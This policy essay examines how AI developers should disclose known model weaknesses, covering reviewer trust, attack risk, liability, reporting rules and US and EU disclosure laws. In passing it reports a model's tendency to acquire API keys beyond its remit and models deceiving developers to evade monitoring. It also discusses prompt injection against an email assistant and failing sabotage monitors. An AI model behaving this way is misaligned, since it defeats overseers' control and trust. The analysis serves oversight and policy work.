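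Now suppose the developer adds that it checked all 20 of its experiments in the same way and found only this one flaw. If its checks were reliable, a careless developer would usually have found about four. The chance that the developer is careful is now about 87%. The same admission now raises the reviewer's confidence instead of lowering it, because the reviewer knows how thoroughly the developer looked. This fits the finding that students thought better of the politician when he explained how he had found the problem.

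Candour is good evidence about the faults a developer knows of, but METR was concerned about faults that Anthropic had missed, which candour can't reveal. A developer that discloses a flaw in one experiment should therefore also say what it did to check the others. METR's review doesn't mention whether Anthropic did so.

The case doesn't cleanly test whether candour earns trust. The flaw had made the model look more dangerous than it probably was, so Anthropic had an interest in correcting it. METR's account also doesn't make clear whether Anthropic volunteered the information or was answering a question. In another private disclosure, one less comfortable for the company, Anthropic gave METR more details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys and said that this tendency had no clear source. METR added the tendency to its list of clearly misaligned behaviour and didn't record any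 increase in trust.

### Admitting small faults to hide large ones

If candour does earn trust, a dishonest developer can exploit it by confessing to something trivial. Suppose a developer has two weak claims out of 20, discloses the milder one and hides the other. Without any disclosure, a reviewer who checks one randomly chosen claim a day for five days has a 25% chance of checking the hidden one. If the reviewer instead spends one day on the disclosed weakness and four on randomly chosen claims, the chance falls only to 21%. But if the disclosed weakness takes up all five days, the chance is zero. Selective candour does harm mainly by using up the reviewer's time, so it can work even if it earns no trust.

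Vague confessions, at least, don't seem to help much. In *Stealing thunder*, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) ran four studies that varied how much detail people gave about what they had done. Detailed confessions protected people's reputations. General and moderately specific ones gave weak protection at best, and did not protect others' overall opinion of the person confessing. One of their examples of a vague confession is George W. Bush's mention of past issues with drinking, which left out his arrest for drink-driving.

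A company can be vague about how large a weakness is, as well as about what the weakness is. For example, OpenAI's overview of Astra's safety left out that the decrease in monitorability was "substantial".

The experiments on detail don't settle the harder case, in which a developer describes a minor weakness in detail and leaves out a serious one. It could publish four pages on a bug in one benchmark and nothing about a monitor that doesn't work. Reviewers can make this riskier for the developer by asking it to rank its known weaknesses by how much each would change the conclusion, and to confirm in writing that it has left out nothing more serious. A developer that is hiding something then has to refuse or lie outright, as with METR's checklist.

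### From students to expert reviewers

Most participants in these experiments were students who briefly judged a stranger. AI safety reviewers spend days or weeks on a technical argument, can ask for the data, and have professional reputations to protect. They also know the developer wants a favourable verdict, which could matter a great deal. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that organisations benefited from breaking bad news themselves when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. *The Disclosure-Dislike Effect*, a working paper on people such as influencers and entrepreneurs, found that audiences can read an admission of vulnerability as manipulation and like the speaker less for it.

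The study closest to professional judgement is *Should I admit my wrongdoings?* (Guchait, Guzzo and colleagues, 2023), which used hospitality managers instead of students. The managers gave significantly better performance ratings to employees who admitted a mistake before anyone else reported it, so the effect isn't confined to undergraduates. Taking responsibility also worked better than blaming others. But a manager who rates an employee is partly judging character, while a safety reviewer is supposed to judge an argument. Admitting a mistake may justify a better rating for an employee's honesty, but disclosing that a monitor misses half of all sabotage attempts doesn't make the monitor more effective.

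The effect may also vary by company and culture. Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, found that when a company already had a good reputation, consumers responded no differently if it disclosed bad news itself. An AI developer that reviewers distrust might therefore gain more from admitting a weakness than one they already regard as honest, if they believe the admission. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that disclosing first may not work equally well everywhere, though six pairs are too few to show where it fails.

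Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same safety report in two versions, one that declares a weakness and one that leaves them to discover it, with a second fault hidden in both. They could then measure whether the declaration changed how much the reviewers trusted the other claims and whether they still found the hidden fault. If the effect on trust were as small as in the student experiments, a correlation of about 0.1, a reliable study would need nearly 800 reviewers, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in the world do this work full-time.

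## When disclosure adds to the harm or the cost

Publishing a weakness can do damage even if it makes the developer more credible. Attackers may use the information before customers have protected themselves. The disclosure may also lead to lawsuits, or drive customers to a rival that has searched less thoroughly for its own faults.

### Informing attackers

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical email assistant finds a kind of hostile message that gets past its filter. Let r be the chance that someone exploits this flaw in the next six months if the developer keeps quiet, and a the chance if it publishes. Let m be the share of the harm that customers and others prevent because of the warning. If every exploit would otherwise do the same amount of harm, disclosure reduces the expected harm when

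a(1 − m) < r

The table applies this test to three invented cases, all with r = 0.3.

| What the developer does | a | m | a(1 − m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything; most customers can protect themselves | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.24 | Less harm, so disclose |
| Publishes everything; fewer customers can protect themselves | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | More harm, so hold back |
| Publishes the danger but not the method; fewer customers can protect themselves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Less harm, so disclose |

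When a is 0.8, the warning has to prevent more than 62.5% of the harm to be worth giving. The third row shows that the developer can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the attack method out of the warning. For example, a law firm can stop the assistant from sending mail without knowing how an attacker would word the hostile message.

The formula leaves out a lot. Publication may attract more attackers, so that each exploit reaches more customers. If that made the average exploit 25% more harmful, the 0.24 in the first row would rise to 0.30 and disclosure would have no advantage. An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed among customers. A bank with a security team might prevent nearly all the harm, while a small charity that never reads the warning prevents none.

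If the developer can repair the filter for everyone in two days, it should do so before publishing, because the chance of an exploit in that time is probably tiny. Waiting is also easier to reverse, since the developer can't take back what it has published. But the formula leaves out benefits of disclosure beyond this one flaw, such as prompting other developers to check their own filters.

A developer that prefers not to disclose can also get that answer by choosing a low r. Someone with no stake in the decision should therefore make the estimates and try a range of values to see whether the answer changes.

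The test applies only to weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose. If the assistant sometimes attaches the wrong file, there may be no attacker to inform. Flaws in monitoring AI agents are less clear-cut, because a future model could learn about them from a published report in its training data.

### How often someone else finds the flaw

The value of r depends partly on whether anyone else would find the weakness. Two 2017 studies of conventional software give very different estimates.

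Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presents RAND Corporation research on 207 exploits and the zero-day vulnerabilities behind them, which are flaws that the public did not know about when they were found. The exploits covered the years 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group that RAND used as a stand-in for a government's hackers. In a typical year, other people found and publicised 5.7% of the flaws that the group was holding. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

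In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often two independent parties reported the same serious flaw to a software maker. This happened to 12.7% of the flaws in their data. The rate was 10.8% for the 1,798 flaws in the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the 352 in the Android operating system. The rates within three months were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, at least ten times RAND's figure for 90 days.

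*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* reports that its original estimate was even higher, at 15% to 20% a year. The estimate fell after a manual check of the Chrome records showed that some duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

The studies looked at different flaws, which probably explains much of the gap. RAND's group looked for flaws it could turn into working exploits, and those may be harder to find. Herr and colleagues used flaws people had reported in popular open-source programs, where many others were searching at the same time. They think their figures are too low, because once a patch comes out, people have little reason to report the flaw again.

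Neither study measures how often attackers secretly find and exploit an undisclosed flaw, which is what a developer most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND counted flaws that became public, while critics of secrecy worry about hostile governments that find a flaw and tell nobody. Herr and colleagues would miss those discoveries too. Counts of discoveries also don't measure exploitation, since someone who finds a flaw doesn't necessarily exploit it.

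Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how effective a warning would need to be. The table treats each rediscovery rate as if it were r and keeps a at 0.8.

| Source of the estimate | r | Share of harm that the warning must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 90 days | 0.9% | More than 99% |
| RAND, one year | 5.7% | More than 93% |
| Herr and colleagues, all software | 12.7% | More than 84% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | More than 73% |
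| RAND, 14 years | 40% | More than 50% |

Delaying disclosure briefly while the developer prepares a repair is much easier to justify than delaying it indefinitely. A developer that cites RAND's 90-day figure should have a repair planned within about 90 days.

Ablon also gives a reason to doubt that disclosing a single flaw achieves much. If two groups of searchers rarely find the same flaw, the software may contain a great many, and an attacker who loses one can use another. The email assistant might have this problem. If thousands of differently worded messages can get past its filter, blocking one wording protects customers very little. Telling them that the filter is unreliable would help them more.

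These rates may not carry over to AI. Finding a serious flaw in a browser usually takes specialist skill, but anyone who can write an email can try to fool the assistant. That suggests a higher r for simple attacks on AI products, though developers can't work out how much higher from browser statistics.

### Faster repairs and faster attacks

Publication can also speed up the repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance of release stayed constant from week to week, disclosure would cut an average wait of ten weeks to about four. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws.

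Disclosure also speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared security flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. According to a Temple University course summary of the study, the total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier and over a shorter period.

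These findings are compatible because publication makes both the company and the attackers hurry, and the outcome depends on which of them reaches customers first. Herr and colleagues note that users often wait months to install a patch, so releasing one doesn't end the danger. Attacks that come earlier can therefore do more damage, even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

Arora and colleagues' result is a better argument for letting outsiders publish flaws than for having a developer publish its own immediately. A company that ignores a private report may need public pressure before it acts. A developer that is already repairing its own flaw as fast as it can gains little from that pressure, while publication still exposes its customers to attacks sooner. But if the developer keeps postponing the repair, a commitment to publish could get it finished.

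### Why AI weaknesses may be harder to fix

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers took many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security without checking that those ideas fit AI. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Other researchers objected that attackers could build such models themselves and that defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students published their own version of GPT-2 to show how easy it was to copy.

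Arguments for disclosure often work for software because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. A system that detected fake voices might have to monitor ordinary calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

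Attackers can also learn to evade detection. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" describes Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, and a system to detect its output. The paper reports that articles that got past the detector were harder to catch unless the detector was retrained on many new examples.

Physical security has a similar problem. In 2003, a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. The only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair.

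When no good repair exists, the warning prevents a smaller share of the harm, so m in the test above is lower. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only misuse, and they acknowledge that openness has other benefits, including helping outsiders hold laboratories to account.

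Their paper is mainly about research that gives attackers a new ability. A developer that discloses a fault in its own product is in a somewhat better position, because it can fix a model that runs on its own servers for every customer at once. It can't fix copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

The developer may not have a complete fix even for a system on its own servers. It might update the email assistant's filter to block a new kind of message within days, but the assistant would still be prone to mistaking text in an email for its owner's instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals" of a system or whether a superficial change could remove it. The assistant has both kinds of weakness, and the developer should treat them differently.

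Attackers already know that assistants can mistake text they read for instructions, so publishing the fact hardly changes their behaviour. If disclosure doesn't increase the rate of attacks, a warning is worthwhile as long as it prevents any harm. But few people know the exact wording that gets past the current filter, and publishing it would help many attackers and very few customers. The developer should therefore tell customers about the general weakness and withhold the wording, at least until it has repaired the filter.

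Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people with enough skill to use the information but not enough to discover it. They are replying to an argument developers sometimes make, that the most capable attackers already know everything. A government's hackers may gain nothing from a report that is very useful to an ordinary fraudster.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. In their view, researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is good advice for writing a common policy, since otherwise everyone could publish and use everyone else as the excuse. It's less helpful to a developer that has to predict what will happen this month. If another team is about to publish the same flaw, r is higher, and not telling customers would only leave them unprepared.

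### Admissions and lawsuits

Injured people can learn from an admission that they have someone to sue, and can use it as written evidence in court. Doctors and hospitals have long feared this, and one American health system changed its policy in a way that let researchers study the results.

Before 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually gave compensation claims to defence lawyers. From July 2001, it investigated each claim. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. Otherwise, it explained why it had found no error and defended itself vigorously. The programme was fully in place by February 2003. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

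| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

An encounter is a hospital discharge or an outpatient visit. The "after" period starts in February 2003 for the first two rows and in July 2001 for the others. Total liability costs fell by about 59% as a share of the health system's revenue. At the lower average cost per lawsuit, the health system could have faced 78% more lawsuits than before without paying more for them in total.

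This kind of comparison can't show that disclosure caused the fall. The timing is suggestive, because the rate of new claims was stable before July 2001 and began to drop after it, but malpractice claims also declined across Michigan in the later years of the study. The health system also started offering compensation early and linking its investigations to patient safety work, and either change could have reduced lawsuits by itself. A comparison with similar hospitals that kept the old approach over the same years would help separate the programme's effect from the general decline.

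The health system was also unusual in that it had its own insurance company and normally settled claims in its own name, so individual doctors had less to fear from admitting a mistake. Kachalia and colleagues could not tell which claims had begun with the hospital's own disclosure.

They mention one other hospital with a similar programme, a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. Nine years after its programme began, it had moved from the top quarter of its peer group for malpractice payments to the bottom quarter. Its patients were mostly veterans, and a special federal law governed claims against it, so it may not be typical either.

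Other researchers had used a model to predict that disclosure could raise liability costs. That is plausible, since some patients would have no reason to claim unless the hospital told them that an error caused their injury. The Michigan results are evidence that costs don't have to rise, but not that they would fall elsewhere.

An AI developer is in a different position from the hospital, which dealt with patients one at a time after they had been harmed and could offer them money. A developer that announces a weakness in advance is speaking to thousands of people, most of whom haven't been hurt. If someone is hurt later, the announcement may help prove that the developer knew about the danger.

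That risk remains if the developer stays silent, because a court could order it to hand over test results that show the same thing. The developer would then also have to explain why it had warned nobody. A clear early warning might help its defence, if it can show that customers had the information they needed to avoid the harm.

Michigan's practice suggests that a developer should investigate before it admits fault, and offer something along with the admission, such as a repair or compensation. If disclosure still leads to more valid claims, the developer has a financial reason to keep quiet, but the public doesn't, because the extra payouts go to people the product harmed.

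### When the careful developer looks worse

Suppose two developers each have a product with 20 serious flaws. The first searches thoroughly, finds 12, and publishes and repairs them. The second finds only two and does the same. A customer who compares the published lists will think that the second product is safer, although it still has 18 serious flaws and the first has eight.

AI companies face comparisons like this. METR could publish its long lists of objections only because Anthropic wrote risk reports and let METR review them. A company can avoid such objections by not writing risk reports, and can avoid embarrassing test results by not inviting outside testers.

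Press coverage can make the difference more visible. The Next Web's headline about Anthropic's contractor platforms gave the number of chats and said the bioweapon filters were off, but left out the reassuring result of Anthropic's search for misuse. A rival that had never checked its own contractor platforms would have avoided such a headline.

These cases show how a careful company could look worse, but they don't show that Anthropic lost any customers. Expert readers may also judge disclosures more fairly. METR, for instance, took OpenAI's reports of misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol as a good sign. The risk of unfair judgment is greater with customers who see only the headline or the length of the list.

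If customers do punish candour, a developer may stay silent even though it would prefer everyone to be open. Imagine two developers that share 100 customers equally when both disclose their weaknesses or both keep quiet. If only one discloses, ten of its customers move to the other:

| | Rival discloses | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses | 50 customers | 40 customers |
| Developer keeps quiet | 60 customers | 50 customers |

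The developer has ten more customers if it keeps quiet than if it discloses, whatever the rival does. Both will therefore keep quiet, although neither would lose anything if both disclosed.

### Common reporting rules

In this example, a rule that makes both developers disclose solves the problem. A useful rule would also have to cover testing. If developers must report every flaw they find but can decide how hard to look, the easiest way to shorten the list is to look less. They should therefore run the same core tests under similar conditions, and report how much effort they put into testing and which areas they did not examine.

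Developers may train their models to do well on the core tests, which would make the results less informative. Keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder. A developer that runs tests beyond the core set could still look worse because of what it finds. Its report could list those findings separately, so that customers can compare developers on the core tests alone.

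A national rule won't bind a foreign competitor, and a developer may reasonably complain if its rival can sell the same product without filling in the form. Large customers could reduce this problem without waiting for a new law by requiring the same form from every company that wants their business, wherever it is based.

The example also assumes that joint disclosure leaves the total number of customers unchanged. If ten of the 100 gave up AI products after reading the reports, each developer would keep 45, and both would prefer joint silence. The industry might then oppose the rule. But those customers would have left because they understood the risk better, so losing them is a poor reason to withhold the information.

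### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from a particular penalty if it meets certain conditions. A developer might need one because fines can discourage disclosure. Suppose a regulator fines companies £10 million for a certain weakness and has a 20% chance of discovering it on its own. A developer that keeps quiet would pay £2 million on average, while one that reports the weakness would pay £10 million for certain.

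The regulator could cut the fine to £1 million for a developer that reports promptly. Reporting would then be cheaper than not reporting. But the expected penalty for having the weakness would also fall, from £2 million to £1 million, so the developer would have less reason to prevent the weakness.

Alternatively, the regulator could keep the ordinary fine at £10 million and set the fine for concealment at £60 million. Silence would then cost a developer £12 million on average, so it would do better to report, and it would still have a strong reason to avoid the weakness. However, the regulator would have to prove that the developer knew about the weakness. A developer might also avoid looking for weaknesses so that it had nothing to conceal, unless the rules required it to test.

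A sensible compromise would protect the report more than the conduct it describes. The regulator could agree not to use a report made promptly as evidence against the company, while people who were harmed could still sue using other evidence, such as system logs. The protection could also depend on the company fixing the weakness. It shouldn't cover a company that reports a weakness only after a journalist asks about it, since the weakness would have come out anyway.

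The strongest objection to safe harbours is that companies could use them to gain immunity with little effort. A developer might report dozens of weaknesses in vague terms and later claim that one of them covered whatever went wrong. Requiring the developer to state the conditions under which each weakness appears, the likely harm and the planned repair would make this much harder.

### Alarm, overload and false reassurance

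A warning can cause harm even if no attacker reads it. When language models began producing convincing text, some people suggested simply warning the public that more of what they read might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to distrust true information as well. Telling users to decide for themselves also doesn't help if they have no good options. A warning should therefore come with a step that people can take.

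Too many warnings can bury the important ones. Herr and colleagues note that even software companies can be overwhelmed by flaw reports and have to decide which flaws to fix first. Customers are less able to judge which warnings matter most, so the developer could give the complete list only to reviewers and specialists.

Customers may also read a disclosure as a sign that the problem is under control. If the email assistant's developer announces that it has blocked a new kind of hostile message, some customers may stop checking what the assistant sends, even though other hostile messages still get through. The announcement should say that customers need to keep checking.

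## Whom to tell, when, and what the law requires

A developer can disclose a weakness in stages, with different details for different people. For example, it can give a reviewer its full test records today, tell customers tomorrow which setting to switch off, and publish the technical details once it has fixed the problem.

### What each audience can do

Suppose the developer of the email assistant has found a new kind of hostile message that gets past its filter. Five groups could use this information in different ways.

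| Audience | What it can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Change their verdict; test the repair | The messages that worked, how often they worked, and the test records |
| Authorities | Warn other companies; check that the repair happens | How many people are exposed, how badly, and when the repair is due |
| Affected third parties, such as people who write to the customers | Send sensitive documents another way | Whether the assistant may have leaked their messages, and what to do about it |
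| Customers | Stop the assistant from sending mail; check what it has already sent | Which versions and permissions are affected, and which setting to change |
| The public | Choose another product; press the company or the government to act | How large the problem is, how long it has lasted, and what is still uncertain |

Only the reviewers need the hostile messages themselves. A notice sent to 50,000 customers will probably reach an attacker within hours, so the developer should write it assuming attackers will read it.

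Third parties are the hardest group to reach. The developer has no list of the people who write to its customers, and searching the customers' mail to make one would invade their privacy again. It can ask customers to pass the warning on, but some won't. A public notice may be the only way to reach the rest, so there is reason to publish one even if the developer has already told every customer.

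Authorities can compare reports from different companies. If three developers privately report the same kind of hostile message, an agency can alert the whole industry, whereas each developer on its own might think it had an isolated fault.

Developers also need to tell reviewers about weaknesses discovered after a review ends. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them fails. A developer that finds a weakness in its filter should therefore check which past findings relied on that filter and stop citing them until the reviewer has reassessed them.

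### Telling those who can fix it first

Software companies usually order these steps through a standard practice called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can repair it, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to release a repair. If the maker meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In 2025, Project Zero also began publicly naming the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, while still withholding the details.

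Without a deadline, the maker might postpone the repair indefinitely. The deadline works because someone else can publish the weakness if the maker misses it. A developer that finds a weakness in its own model is both finder and maker, so if it misses its own deadline, outsiders may not know there was one. To prevent this, the developer can tell a reviewer the date and give them the right to publish a description of the weakness if the date passes.

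Some weaknesses of AI models, such as the email assistant's tendency to follow instructions from the wrong people, may have no complete repair. A developer that waits for one before publishing could keep the weakness secret indefinitely, but if it publishes after 90 days, its customers may be no safer than when that period began.

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the finder knows whom to tell. A browser has one maker, but the same AI weakness may affect models from a dozen companies, as well as thousands of products built on them. Telling every affected company privately makes a leak likely, but telling only the largest leaves the rest exposed.

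When a weakness can't be fully repaired, the developer should tie the disclosure deadline to the best available protection. For example, it might need two weeks to add a switch that stops the assistant from sending mail to new addresses. Once customers have the switch, the developer has little reason to keep the general danger secret. If it can't provide even that protection, it has to decide whether to withdraw the feature, because waiting longer won't make anyone safer.

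### Three state laws

American law leaves much of this to the developer. California was the first state to pass a disclosure law for frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the Illinois governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day.

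The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

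| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
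| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The second and fifth duties apply only to large developers, which must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. In Illinois, that duty begins in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. The penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so embarrassment may deter these companies more than the fine.

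Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts about a new model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

None of the three laws requires a developer to list known weaknesses. A developer has to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but not what they concluded. It could therefore write that METR had reviewed its risk assessment and leave out METR's objections, unless the omission made the statement misleading.

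All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer claims that its monitoring would catch sabotage and then finds that it misses half of all attempts, the original claim may have been reasonable, but repeating it after the discovery would be very hard to defend.

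**Redactions.** A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. This is more than some voluntary agreements promised, but California and New York don't require an independent check of the redactions. In Illinois, annual audits will cover compliance with this rule from 2028. In all three states, the rule applies only to text that a developer removes from a document, so a weakness it never wrote down won't show up as a redaction.

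**Incidents.** Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

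Only the fourth can cover an event that has not yet hurt anyone. It could require a developer to report strong evidence of a dangerous weakness, but the word "materially" leaves a lot of room for judgement. An ordinary gap in monitoring that no model has exploited is not an incident.

The deadlines also run from different events. In California, the 15 days begin when the incident is discovered. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, the 72 hours begin either at that point or when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and the law doesn't specify which applies if they differ. A developer that investigates for three weeks before "determining" that an incident has occurred might argue that it reported on time, though that reading would defeat the purpose of a 72-hour deadline.

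The public may not learn about an incident until much later. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from the states' public-records laws. Each state will instead publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few large developers, these yearly reports may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous.

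States can pass reports to other government bodies, and the laws either require or allow officials to consider trade secrets and security risks when they do. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. That could help a state that receives incomplete information, but a shared store of confidential reports would also be an attractive target for thieves.

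None of the three AI laws requires a developer to tell the people or organisations its model has harmed. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require this, and the AI laws leave them in place.

### When employees speak first

An employee may want to report a weakness that the company is keeping quiet. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the company's response. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

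These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a broken monitor may have to rely on other whistleblower laws. They also protect disclosures only to certain recipients, such as the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. Outside reviewers such as METR aren't included, so an employee who wants to tell a reviewer about a weakness still depends on the agreement between the reviewer and the company.

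### New York prepares to enforce its law

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's financial regulator, will administer the RAISE Act. DIGIT has opened a portal where large developers are to register by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. According to The Paypers, a new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks and run its own evaluations of advanced systems.

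DIGIT may be able to close some of the gaps in the law without waiting for the legislature. The New York State Senate gave it the power to make rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. For example, DIGIT could ask for a list of the weaknesses most likely to change a developer's conclusion about catastrophic risk. Companies might object that such a list goes beyond what the legislature intended, but the text allows requirements that promote "safety and transparency".

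### What Illinois's auditors will check

The biggest difference between the three laws is that Illinois requires an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement a first, with no equivalent in the other two states.

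The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

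The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Illinois's public-records exemption mentions unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes hold one. But the text doesn't give officials a clear right to it.

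The auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the law, not whether the risk is acceptable. If the developer follows a framework that sets a lax threshold, the auditor could still find substantial compliance. The section also bans misleading statements, so an auditor with the unredacted evidence can compare it with what the developer told the public, and might catch a claim that a known weakness has made untrue. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met it.

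Illinois requires auditors to be competent but creates no body to license them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit organisation with government-approved standards that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, a developer that receives a harsh report in 2028 can hire a more lenient auditor in 2029.

A future federal rule could replace much of this. Illinois will let developers comply through a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

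### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each model that poses systemic risks, by the time it puts the model on the European market. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office may agree to accept an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

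This is much closer to disclosing residual risk than anything in the American laws. The AI Office also receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Companies publish a summary for the public only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details.

Besides the company's own tests, the Code calls for testing by independent outside evaluators. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Because there are so few evaluators, companies could end up using the second exception often. The company must include any evaluators' reports in its Model Report or justify their absence.

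In Europe, a company's deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. It has two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it injures nobody, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

### Who spoke first in 2026

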